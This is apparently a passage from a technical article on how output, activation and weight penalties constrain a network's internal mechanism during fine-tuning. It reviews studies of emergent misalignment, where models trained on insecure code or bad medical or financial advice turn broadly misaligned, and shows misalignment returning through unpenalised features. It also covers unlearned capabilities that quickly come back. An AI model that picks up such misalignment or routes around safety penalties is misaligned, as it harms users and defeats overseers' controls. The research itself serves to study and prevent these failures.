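the average over x of Σ p₀(y|x) · log(p₀(y|x) / p(y|x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the trained model gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The penalty for this input is about 0.07. A penalty that compared only the most likely token would be zero, so using the full probabilities distinguishes between more networks.

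But each term is weighted by p₀(y|x), so unlikely tokens contribute very little. If the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the trained model makes it a hundred times less likely, the token's term is less than 0.000005.

### What equal outputs fix

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that compute their probabilities as

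p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The embedding f(x) is the final layer's list of M activations, and the unembedding g(y) is a list of M weights for token y. Many language models and image classifiers have this form.

The diversity condition requires both the embeddings and the unembeddings to vary in all M dimensions. This needs more than M tokens, which language models easily have. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and an embedding dimension in the thousands at most.

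Under this condition, if two models with the same M give equal probabilities on every input, their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map. The argument is short:

1. Pick a token y₀. Dividing p(y|x) by p(y₀|x) cancels the denominator, so log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Pick M other tokens for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. The M log-ratios are then Lᵀf(x).
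3. The second model has the same log-ratios, so Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

The matrix in the last step doesn't depend on x, so if a linear readout can compute a quantity from one model's final layer, another linear readout can compute it from the other model's final layer. A KL penalty of exactly zero on all inputs therefore constrains the network internally.

But the second step also shows that this adds little. The final embedding is just the log-probabilities in different coordinates, so it holds no information that isn't in the outputs.

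The theorem places no such constraint on earlier layers. The two models can have different numbers of hidden layers or different architectures, provided their final embeddings have the same dimension. A transformer that sorts a list and one that counts its entries could therefore reach equivalent final embeddings by different steps. Nielsen and colleagues write that extending the analysis to earlier layers would require a similar theorem for intermediate representations, which is an open problem.

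### Why a small KL divergence isn't enough

Training makes the KL penalty small but rarely zero. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation. They start with a model whose unembeddings all have length ρ, then build a second model by reassigning the same vectors among the labels and moving each input's embedding along with its label.

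An example with four labels in two dimensions shows this. In the first model, the unembeddings for cat, dog, truck and ship point right, up, left and down. Each image's embedding has length one and points the same way as its correct label's unembedding. The second model swaps the directions for dog and truck. In the first model, the embeddings of cats and trucks point in opposite directions, and any linear map would keep them opposite. In the second model they are at right angles, so no linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other.

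The table shows what happens as ρ grows. Logits are the numbers f(x)·g(y) before the model converts them to probabilities.

| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Squared distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 72 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 200 |

For a picture of a cat, the first model's least likely label is truck, while the second's is dog. The new arrangement does show in the outputs, but only in labels to which both models assign very low probability. The KL divergence gives those labels almost no weight.

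Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar pair of models. Raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. A correlation of 1 would mean the embeddings were linearly related.

They also found rearranged embeddings in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In one training run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55.

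The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence about KL penalties than it may appear. The two networks performed equally well, but their output probabilities were quite different, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so a KL penalty would have distinguished them easily.

### Output distances that constrain the final layer

The outputs contain the missing information, so a different function-space penalty can use it. Nielsen and colleagues propose the log-likelihood variance distance, which counts very unlikely labels as much as likely ones. For each label, it rescales both models' log-probabilities, takes their difference, and measures how much this difference varies across inputs. It then repeats this with inputs and labels swapped. The largest variation determines the distance, apart from two terms with a small weight.

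If this distance is at most ε, then under a somewhat stronger diversity condition, a measure of dissimilarity between the final layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding dimension. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0001 for a 4,096-dimensional embedding. The bound held in simulations. But even in the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks, where the threshold is 0.25, the distance was about 1.55, so the bound wouldn't have guaranteed anything about those trained classifiers.

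The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits. A small logit distance also guarantees nearly linearly related final embeddings, with a bound that depends on how much the logits vary. The KL divergence can guarantee this too, but only weakly. If no token ever has a probability below τ in either model, then

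(logit distance)² ≤ (4·log(τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence that would be tiny in practice therefore guarantees almost nothing about the embeddings.

To see whether this matters in training, Nielsen and colleagues trained teacher networks to recognise 33 classes of birds and, separately, 33 attributes such as crest colour. They then trained students to match only the teachers' bird-class outputs.

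| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear readout of attributes | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained with KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained with absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained with squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would score about 3% on the attributes. The student trained with KL matched its teacher on the bird classes but had lost nearly all of the attribute information that a linear readout could use.

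The choice of distance may not explain the whole difference, because the students trained to minimise KL divergence may also have trained more slowly or less stably. They ended up with a higher KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained on logits did, so they had not matched the outputs as closely as they could have.

Matching logits also has a drawback if the reference model's probabilities for unlikely tokens are mostly noise, because a penalty on logits preserves that noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

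### Adding more inputs

Two mechanisms that give the same outputs on the inputs used for the penalty may give different outputs elsewhere. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives the example of the function |x|, which on the interval from −1 to 1 is identical to a triangle wave that repeats forever. A penalty computed on that interval has the same value for a network that has learned |x| and one that has learned the wave. At x = 2, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so adding that input would distinguish them.

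A designer can therefore make a function-space penalty more selective fairly easily, by including text on which an undesired mechanism gives different outputs. Even the transformers that Sun and Toneva built to sort or count weren't all perfect, and if they fail on different lists, adding those lists would separate them. But the designer has to know, or guess, where the mechanisms' outputs differ.

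Matching outputs on a few inputs can also affect behaviour on very different inputs, because the same weights process all of them. The clearest examples come from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a version in which a teacher prompted to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers can inherit the preference for cats. The effect is most consistent when the student and teacher derive from the same model.

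*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simpler case. A teacher learns to classify handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same initial weights then learns to match only those extra outputs, and only on random noise. The student can still acquire some of the teacher's ability to classify digits, even though it never receives a digit or a label.

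According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the shared starting point matters because both networks need the same internal structures linking a trait to small shifts in the outputs. In fine-tuning, the trained model begins as an exact copy of the reference model, so a KL penalty might preserve more of the reference model than we would expect from the inputs alone. This would be an effect of training, not of the penalty's value.

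It isn't clear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the original weights. If that is right, the language-model results may not apply when fine-tuning changes all the weights.

### How training selects a mechanism

The training method can determine which mechanism in a fibre a network ends up with. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), two networks draw the same skull with different mechanisms because different search methods produced them. Each network draws its image by turning a pixel's coordinates into a colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images by evolution. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent to draw the same image.

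The two networks take only pixel coordinates as input, so their outputs could be compared across the whole image, and they matched. But their hidden units were very different. Those in the evolved network tended to represent coherent features, and changing one of its weights opened the skull's mouth smoothly. The network trained by gradient descent was disorganised, and changing a weight usually distorted the image.

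These are tiny networks that each produce a single image, and the two search methods differ in many ways. We can't tell from this comparison which of those differences mattered, or whether large language models are similarly disorganised. The comparison does show that a penalty on outputs at every pixel would leave a large internal difference unconstrained.

The starting weights can also decide the outcome. Take the earlier network with two linear hidden units, incoming weights a, outgoing weights b and output (a·b)x. If the loss depends only on the output, the gradient for a is some multiple of b, and the gradient for b is the same multiple of a. Suppose we fine-tune the network to output 0.5x instead of x, using very small steps:

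- From solution A, with a = b = (1, 0), the second unit has no gradient, so it stays at zero and the first unit does all the work.
- From solution C, with a = b = (0.6, 0.8), both weight vectors shrink without changing direction, so the second unit still contributes 64% of the output.

Adding a function-space penalty changes only the size of the multiple. It can alter how far and how fast training goes, but it can't shift computation from one unit to the other.

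Weight decay can change the mechanism. Solution D has a = (1, 1) and b = (2, −1), so its two paths partly cancel. The sum a + b is (3, 0) and the difference a − b is (−1, 2). If we keep training towards f(x) = x with a little weight decay, the task loss keeps the sum from shrinking to zero, but the difference decays to zero. The network ends with a and b both close to (1, 0), which is solution A. The output stays close to x, but the paths no longer cancel. Weight decay can do this because D has a larger sum of squared weights than A. It doesn't move C towards A, because C and A have the same sum of squared weights.

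The architecture also affects the mechanism. A network with one hidden unit could implement A but not C or D. In small classifiers with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar output distributions and final embeddings across random initialisations. A function-space penalty might therefore appear to preserve a mechanism when the architecture and the optimiser are mostly responsible for preserving it.

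### Why equal outputs may not be enough

People often continue to train models, and two models that give the same outputs on every possible input can respond differently to the same training. They can also respond differently to noise in their weights, as experiments by Braun and colleagues showed. If nobody will change a model again, a designer who cares only about its behaviour can work with outputs alone, because users would see no difference between it and another model with the same outputs.

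The absolute value function gives a simple example. Consider two networks:

- k·(max(0, x) + max(0, −x))
- k₁·max(0, x) + k₂·max(0, −x)

If k, k₁ and k₂ are all 1, both networks output |x| for every x. Suppose we fine-tune just these outer weights, using only positive inputs, until the output for those inputs is 2x. The first network then outputs 2|x| everywhere, while the second still outputs |x| for negative inputs. We couldn't have predicted this difference from the original outputs, which were identical. Which result is better depends on whether the change was meant to apply to negative inputs.

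Lehman and Stanley tested larger versions of this difference. They repeatedly fine-tuned networks on one part of the input range, first towards a variation of the original function and then back, and measured the damage on the rest. Networks with a single encoding of a regularity, such as symmetry, forgot substantially less than ordinary trained networks whose outputs were equally good at the start. This advantage depended on the fine-tuning being compatible with the regularity. For example, too large a change in slope could break the symmetry even when the new target was symmetric. Their best networks came from Picbreeder or were built by hand, so the results show that such networks can exist but don't show that ordinary training will find them.

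The most direct test on language models comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean. They also trained an "oracle" of the same size on English alone, to represent a model that had never learned Korean. They then used a KL loss to train two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

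In both cases the KL loss fell almost to zero. Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates. At every learning rate, the student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two. The student that started from random weights learned it at close to the oracle's speed. The pattern was the same in a similar experiment, where a 300-million-parameter model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

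The matching data included Korean text and multiplication problems, so the KL loss covered the inputs on which the capability would appear, but it still didn't remove whatever allowed the first student to relearn so quickly. The outputs weren't exactly equal, and small differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens may have remained. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what a KL penalty achieves in practice, but it doesn't prove that the two students were in the same fibre.

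Training a new network to match a model's outputs can also fail to transfer capabilities hidden in the model's weights. Lee and colleagues first suppressed multiplication and division in a model with a standard unlearning method. This reduced accuracy on those problems from about 87% to 1%, but a little training could restore it. They then trained a randomly initialised student to match the suppressed model's outputs. The student had the same suppressed behaviour but relearned the two operations much more slowly than its teacher, because most of the hidden capability had not transferred.

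To test starting points in between, Lee and colleagues shrank the suppressed model's weights and added noise before training it to recover its former outputs. With more damage, the model took more training to recover those outputs and was slower to relearn the suppressed ability afterwards. Resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the damage in the language experiment, but in the arithmetic experiment it increased little until the original weights had shrunk by more than half. This pattern makes it hard to attribute the difference between the first two students to an accident of training.

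The method was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, a larger published model. Lee and colleagues could retrain it on only 0.015% as much text as its developers had used, so they had to damage its weights less. The model became more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, but its average score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off.

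## What happens in fine-tuning when outputs, activations or weights are penalised?

In the unlearning experiments, the students were trained only to match another model's outputs. Fine-tuning is harder to constrain, because the penalty must preserve part of a model while the task loss changes another part. Researchers have tried penalising outputs, activations and weights, and each method leaves different changes to the model unpenalised.

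### What each penalty ignores

In this table, p₀, H₀, θ₀ and W₀ are the reference model's output probabilities, its activations, its weights and the weight matrix of one of its layers. The columns of Q are directions in that layer's input that the designer wants to protect.

| Penalty | Formula | Function-preserving changes to the trained model that it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between outputs | average of Σ p₀·log(p₀/p) | All |
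| Squared distance between activations | ‖H − H₀‖² | Those that leave the measured activations the same |
| Squared distance between weights | ‖θ − θ₀‖² | None, except in special cases |
| Protection of a subspace | ‖(W − W₀)Q‖² | Those that leave the layer's response to the protected directions the same |

LDIFS, the activation penalty, is invariant to some changes inside a network but not others, which isn't obvious from its formula. It measures how much training changes the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Reordering the hidden units inside a layer doesn't change what the layer adds, so it doesn't affect LDIFS. But LDIFS rises if training rotates the residual stream.

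Weight distance rises even when training only relabels hidden units. In solution A of the four-weight network, where a = b = (1, 0), swapping the two hidden units gives a squared weight distance of 4 but leaves the output the same, whereas halving a₁ gives only 0.25 but halves the output.

Subspace protection mostly allows changes that alter the function, because the layer's response to inputs perpendicular to the protected directions can change in any way.

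### Emergent misalignment with output and activation penalties

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers to produce emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data to unrelated questions. They held out a tenth of the 6,000 examples in each dataset for testing. Another language model then scored the answers to 24 general questions and 30 questions from the training domain. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but was still coherent.

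Each cell shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions from the training domain. A good penalty would lower the first number without changing the second, which measures how well the model learned its task.

| Training data | No penalty | KL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.6 / 53.0 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 26.8 / 22.0 |
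| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 20.2 / 51.3 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 24.4 / 17.7 |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset, but also 31% to 62% of the behaviour the model was supposed to learn. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. These results come from single runs, and the legal result for the same KL setting appears as 2.2% in one table and 3.0% in another, so small differences mean little.

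How selectively the KL penalty reduced general misalignment depended on the data. For insecure code, a weaker penalty (λ = 0.03 instead of 0.1) reduced general misalignment to 0.5% and left misalignment in the training domain at 50.2%. For legal advice, λ = 0.03 left general misalignment at 18.4%, and λ = 0.3 removed nearly all misalignment, both general and in the training domain.

LDIFS, which penalises activation distance, had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It didn't affect learning in the training domain either, so the penalty may have been too weak. We therefore can't conclude that activation distance is worse to penalise than output distance.

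Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that + meant ×, for example. The model got 30% to 38% of these right after ordinary fine-tuning or fine-tuning with LDIFS, but at most 1% with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, however, the KL penalty improved the score from 41.6% to 44.6%.

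The penalty can conflict with the task because Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning data. If the reference model gives the correct next token almost no probability, the total loss for that token, using the KL formula in the table, is lowest when the trained model gives it a probability of 1/(1 + λ). This is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore works against the task on exactly the tokens the model most needs to learn. This doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result, because 91% should have been enough to get many answers right.

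### A KL penalty on other domains

Moving the KL penalty to different data avoids this conflict. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

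The first approach was to mix in good advice from other domains. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. General misalignment fell to zero only with twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They then kept the medical data for the task loss and computed a KL penalty on matching questions and answers from other domains, such as finance. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This penalty has the same invariance to function-preserving changes as the one in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, so invariance can't explain the different result. One obvious difference is that this penalty didn't oppose the medical answers directly.

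When Turner and colleagues removed the penalty from the narrowly misaligned model and continued training on the medical data, the model became generally misaligned again. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow.

With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions at first, but became generally misaligned when Turner and colleagues scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general behaviour too weakly for it to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty stayed only narrowly misaligned under the same scaling. The scaling result is better evidence of an internal difference than the initial misalignment rates, which were zero for both kinds of model.

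Turner and colleagues also found that the general solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one, typically with a smaller change to the weights, and that noise in the weights harmed it less. But its outputs had about twice the KL divergence from the original model's, on both medical and general questions. A penalty on weight distance could therefore favour the generally misaligned model, while a penalty on output distance favours the narrow one.

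### Penalising a few internal features

LDIFS treats every change in the measured activations alike. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead penalised changes in 20 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers. They chose the features in three steps:

1. Compare the original model with a misaligned fine-tuned version, and find the features whose activations changed most.
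2. Keep those that could cause misalignment when added to the original model's activations and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned model's.
3. Rank the remaining features by how strongly they changed behaviour without making the answers incoherent.

The penalty is the squared change, relative to the reference model, in each chosen feature that moves in the direction associated with misalignment. No other changes are penalised.

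After fine-tuning on bad financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of general questions without the penalty and 2.8% with a strong penalty. However, the strong penalty also left 12% of its answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 reduced misalignment by a similar amount without this incoherence. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment with six other kinds of training data. Penalising random features had little or no effect in comparison, so the choice of features mattered.

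The useful strengths were between about 1,000 and 100,000. We can't compare these directly with the strengths for LDIFS, because the two penalties measure different quantities. But this range shows why a search that stops at λ = 1 may miss the useful strengths.

The penalty became less effective with longer training. Misalignment gradually returned, even at high strengths, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

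- The features had changed meaning, so the penalty no longer measured what it did at the start. The autoencoder could still reconstruct layer 20's activations well, which is weak evidence against this.
- Later layers had learned to produce misaligned answers without a signal from layer 20. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.
- The model was using other directions at layer 20. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's as it wrote each answer removed the misalignment, and a new search found further features that could control it.

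Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower, which also supports the third explanation. The penalty held down 20 features, but misalignment could return through others. This form of gaming doesn't depend on any function-preserving transformation. A penalty can be sensitive to every rotation and rescaling of the features it measures and still leave most of the layer unconstrained.

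### Protecting directions found from activations

A designer who wants to preserve a particular ability can choose the protected directions by running the model on examples of that ability. Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, do this separately for each layer. They collect the layer's input activations on 500 to 1,000 unlabelled examples and take the 16 directions along which these activations are largest overall. These are the columns of Q. The main part of the weight update is

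ΔW = P_U·M·P_Q, with P_Q = I − QQᵀ.

Training can choose any matrix M, but P_Q removes the protected directions from the input before M acts on it, so ΔW has no effect on them. P_U prevents the update from changing the 100 strongest output directions of the layer's original weights. The full method adds a small adjustment that can act on the protected directions, but it made little difference to the results.

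Zhou and Xie call this function-space protection, but it constrains the response of individual layers, so it is not a function-space penalty in the sense used here. It also sets the change on protected directions to zero, whereas a penalty would only discourage change.

This can constrain a mechanism quite strongly. Suppose that, on examples that use the preserved ability, the activations lie entirely within the protected directions at every layer, and nothing else in the network changes. The first layer then gives the same output as before, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on. The whole computation on those examples stays the same. In practice, 16 directions capture only part of the activations, so the guarantee is partial.

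In their main ablation, Zhou and Xie replaced Q with the 100 input directions that the layer's original weight matrix amplifies most, and kept the rest of this update the same. They used Qwen3-1.7B, which they had first trained on either translation or school mathematics. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the correct text, so lower is better.

| Ability to preserve | New task | Before | Unprotected | Weight-derived directions | Activation-derived directions |
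|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (perplexity) | Parsing sentences | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| Translation (perplexity) | Mathematics | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Mathematics (% correct) | Translation | 49.7 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 48.8 |

Protecting activation-derived directions preserved the old ability better each time, with similar performance on the new task. Protecting weight-derived directions was slightly worse than no protection, even though it covered 100 directions instead of 16. Both versions place the same kind of constraint on a layer, so this is further evidence that the choice of protected directions can matter as much as the form of the constraint.

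The averages are over five runs, and the differences are small when the new task is mathematics. Perplexity varied by about 0.2 between runs, but the starting model's perplexity varied by about the same amount, so the test data probably caused much of this variation.

Zhou and Xie also tried penalties on weights and outputs. When the new task was parsing, the weight-distance penalty gave a translation perplexity of 4.75, almost the same as no protection. As with LDIFS, the penalty may have been too weak. Matching the original model's outputs on the new task's inputs preserved translation as well as the activation-derived directions did, but this output penalty again made the new task harder to learn. Parsing accuracy fell to 92.1%, compared with 98.6%.

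### Fine-tuning CLIP

These penalties ranked differently in an image study. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, fine-tuned several versions of CLIP on ImageNet, then tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on other kinds of images, such as paintings and sketches. Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on the ordinary photographs and reduces it on the other images.

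The penalty has two parts. One is the squared difference between the trained and reference models' outputs on randomly distorted training images. The other is the KL divergence between the trained model's outputs on the original and distorted versions of each image, which doesn't involve the reference model. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, then on altered images.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
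|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.3 / 49.8 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| No penalty | 76.2 / 45.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
| Weight distance | 77.6 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| Activation distance (LDIFS) | 77.3 / 50.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
| Output distance and consistency | 79.0 / 52.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

The combined penalty did best on all three networks. However, only this method used the reference model's outputs on distorted images, so the extra data may explain some of its advantage. The consistency term alone also raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on altered images from 45.4% to 48.5%. We therefore can't attribute the whole result to penalising outputs instead of activations or weights.

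LDIFS, which did not reduce emergent misalignment, clearly helped both ViT models here. Penalising weight distance also helped on altered images, but it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary images by almost 12 points.

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to recognise animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Before fine-tuning, ViT-B/32 was right on 12.9% of images from new camera locations. Fine-tuning raised this to 60.2%, and adding any of the three penalties raised it to between 65.2% and 72.5%. The reference model had little ability on this task for the penalties to preserve, so they probably helped in some other way, such as by reducing overfitting. Better accuracy on new inputs is therefore not good evidence that a penalty preserved the reference model's mechanism.

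### Does output distance follow internal change?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of other abilities, even without a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the original model's. That divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting across both methods, with an R² of 0.96 in small image networks and 0.71 in language models. The size of the weight change didn't predict forgetting consistently.

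In the image networks, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the output distribution mattered more than the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in language models. The correlation was 0.52, and in some cases a larger KL divergence didn't mean more forgetting.

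Forgetting is still a measure of behaviour, but in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training it on science questions. To find the attention heads that control an answer, they learned a set of heads whose activations, when replaced with those from a different question, changed the answer as expected. They found 297 such heads in the original model. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept about 68% of them and the supervised model kept 52%, even though the reinforcement learning model had the larger KL divergence from the original.

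If this is right, a penalty on output distance could prefer the model whose internal computation changed more. But the evidence is limited. The 297 heads are about half of all the heads in the model, so a random set as large as the supervised model's would include 46% of them on average. We would also need to know how much the selected heads overlap when the search runs twice on the same model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks and Shenfeld and colleagues on the new one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

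### A comparison that would isolate invariance

The penalties in these experiments differ in their data, their strength and the parts of the network they measure, so no experiment isolates the effect of invariance. The amount of training can also affect the results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the task performance. A penalty that only slows learning could therefore appear to block a harmful mechanism.

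A better experiment would use the same reference model, fine-tuning data, penalty inputs and layer throughout, and compare:

- ‖H − H₀‖²
- the smallest value of ‖HR − H₀‖² over all rotations R
- the smallest value of ‖HA − H₀‖² over all invertible matrices A
- the KL divergence between the outputs

The first three penalties apply to the same activations, but each is invariant to more one-sided transformations than the one before. Because of Kornblith's theorem, the third would need more inputs than the layer has units, so all three should use that larger number of inputs. The KL penalty is a useful extreme case, but it also measures the outputs instead of the layer.

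The researchers should run each penalty at many strengths and with several random seeds. They could then compare models that learned the new task equally well, including models trained without a penalty and stopped early. Comparing penalties at the same λ would be unfair, because useful values ranged from 0.03 for one KL penalty to 100,000 for the feature penalty.

The reference model should have a known mechanism, like Sun and Toneva's transformers, which check a list by sorting or counting. Fine-tuning could start from a network that sorts, on a new task that either method can solve. The researchers would then check whether the network still sorts, using a test that none of the penalties had optimised. If invariance weakens the constraint on the mechanism, as the theory suggests, equally accurate networks should switch to counting more often when the penalty ignores the difference between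 sorting and counting. To check that invariance was responsible, the experiment should also include several penalties that ignore the same transformations but measure distance differently.

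## Which transformations should count as leaving the mechanism unchanged?

In the sorting and counting experiment, we would know in advance which internal difference the penalty should detect. Someone fine-tuning a language model usually doesn't know this, but still has to choose a group of transformations that leave the penalty unchanged. The group should include every transformation that affects only the measurement, such as relabelling hidden units, and none that alters the mechanism.

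If a group met both conditions, there would be no trade-off. Its orbits would be exactly the sets of weight settings that share a function and a mechanism, so making a penalty invariant under it would remove only unwanted differences. This is a reasonable objection to treating invariance as a drawback. But to check whether a group meets the conditions, we need to know when two weight settings have the same mechanism, so choosing the group still depends on defining a mechanism.

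### Matching definitions to groups

Yanofsky (2018) worked out how these two problems are related for computer programs in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*. He builds programs from a few basic functions, such as adding one to a number, and combines them in three ways: running one program after another, running two programs on the same input, and repeating a program a number of times set before the loop starts.

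A definition of "algorithm" divides the programs that compute the same function into classes by stating which differences to ignore. For example, two programs might count as the same algorithm if they differ only in the order in which they do two unrelated jobs, or in whether they do them in one loop or two.

Yanofsky considers rearrangements of the whole set of programs that replace each program with one that computes the same function. He then goes back and forth between definitions and groups:

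- Given a definition, take all the rearrangements that keep every program in its class.
- Given a group of rearrangements, put two programs in the same class if some rearrangement in the group turns one into the other.

If we start with a definition, find its group and then find that group's classes, we get the original definition back, but if we start with a group, find its classes and then find the group for those classes, we may get a larger group. Suppose three programs p, q and r compute the same function, and a group contains only the rearrangements that move them round in a cycle. The cycle connects all three, so they form one class. All six rearrangements of the three programs keep them in that class, including the one that swaps p and q and leaves r alone, so the group we get back contains all six. Yanofsky calls a group "restricted" if we get the same group back, and proves that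 restricted groups correspond one-to-one to definitions. Larger restricted groups correspond to coarser definitions.

The determinant-1 matrices in the four-weight network were a similar case, because on fibres with a·b ≠ 0 they had the same orbits as the group of all invertible matrices. An invariant penalty depends only on the orbits, so a designer can treat groups with the same orbits as equivalent.

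The argument works equally well for weight settings, because it uses almost nothing specific to programs. Once a designer has divided each fibre into mechanisms, a group with exactly those orbits always exists. But the group may consist of arbitrary swaps that no formula describes, in which case the designer can find it only by starting from that division.

Yanofsky's correspondence covers only primitive recursive programs, which exclude open-ended loops. He chose them for simplicity, and extending the work to all programs is harder because some never finish on some inputs. If our definition of sameness ignores only how a sequence of steps is grouped, we can check whether two programs are the same by rewriting both in a standard form. Yanofsky notes that if the definition also includes natural rules about loops, there seems to be no general procedure for deciding this, even for primitive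 recursive programs.

### Why one definition may not be enough

In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no way of sorting programs into classes captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", partly because people disagree. For example, to find the greatest common divisor of 21 and 6, one version of Euclid's algorithm subtracts 6 from 21 three times to get 3, while another divides 21 by 6 and gets the remainder 3 in one step. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, although only one requires division.

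Even one person may need different definitions of "the same mechanism" for different purposes. Suppose program P takes the output of program Q as its input. We could run Q once and store its output, which is fast but can take a lot of memory. Or we could run Q again whenever P needs another character, which is slower but takes very little memory. This choice may be a minor implementation detail on a large computer, but on a small device, whether the program works at all may depend on it.

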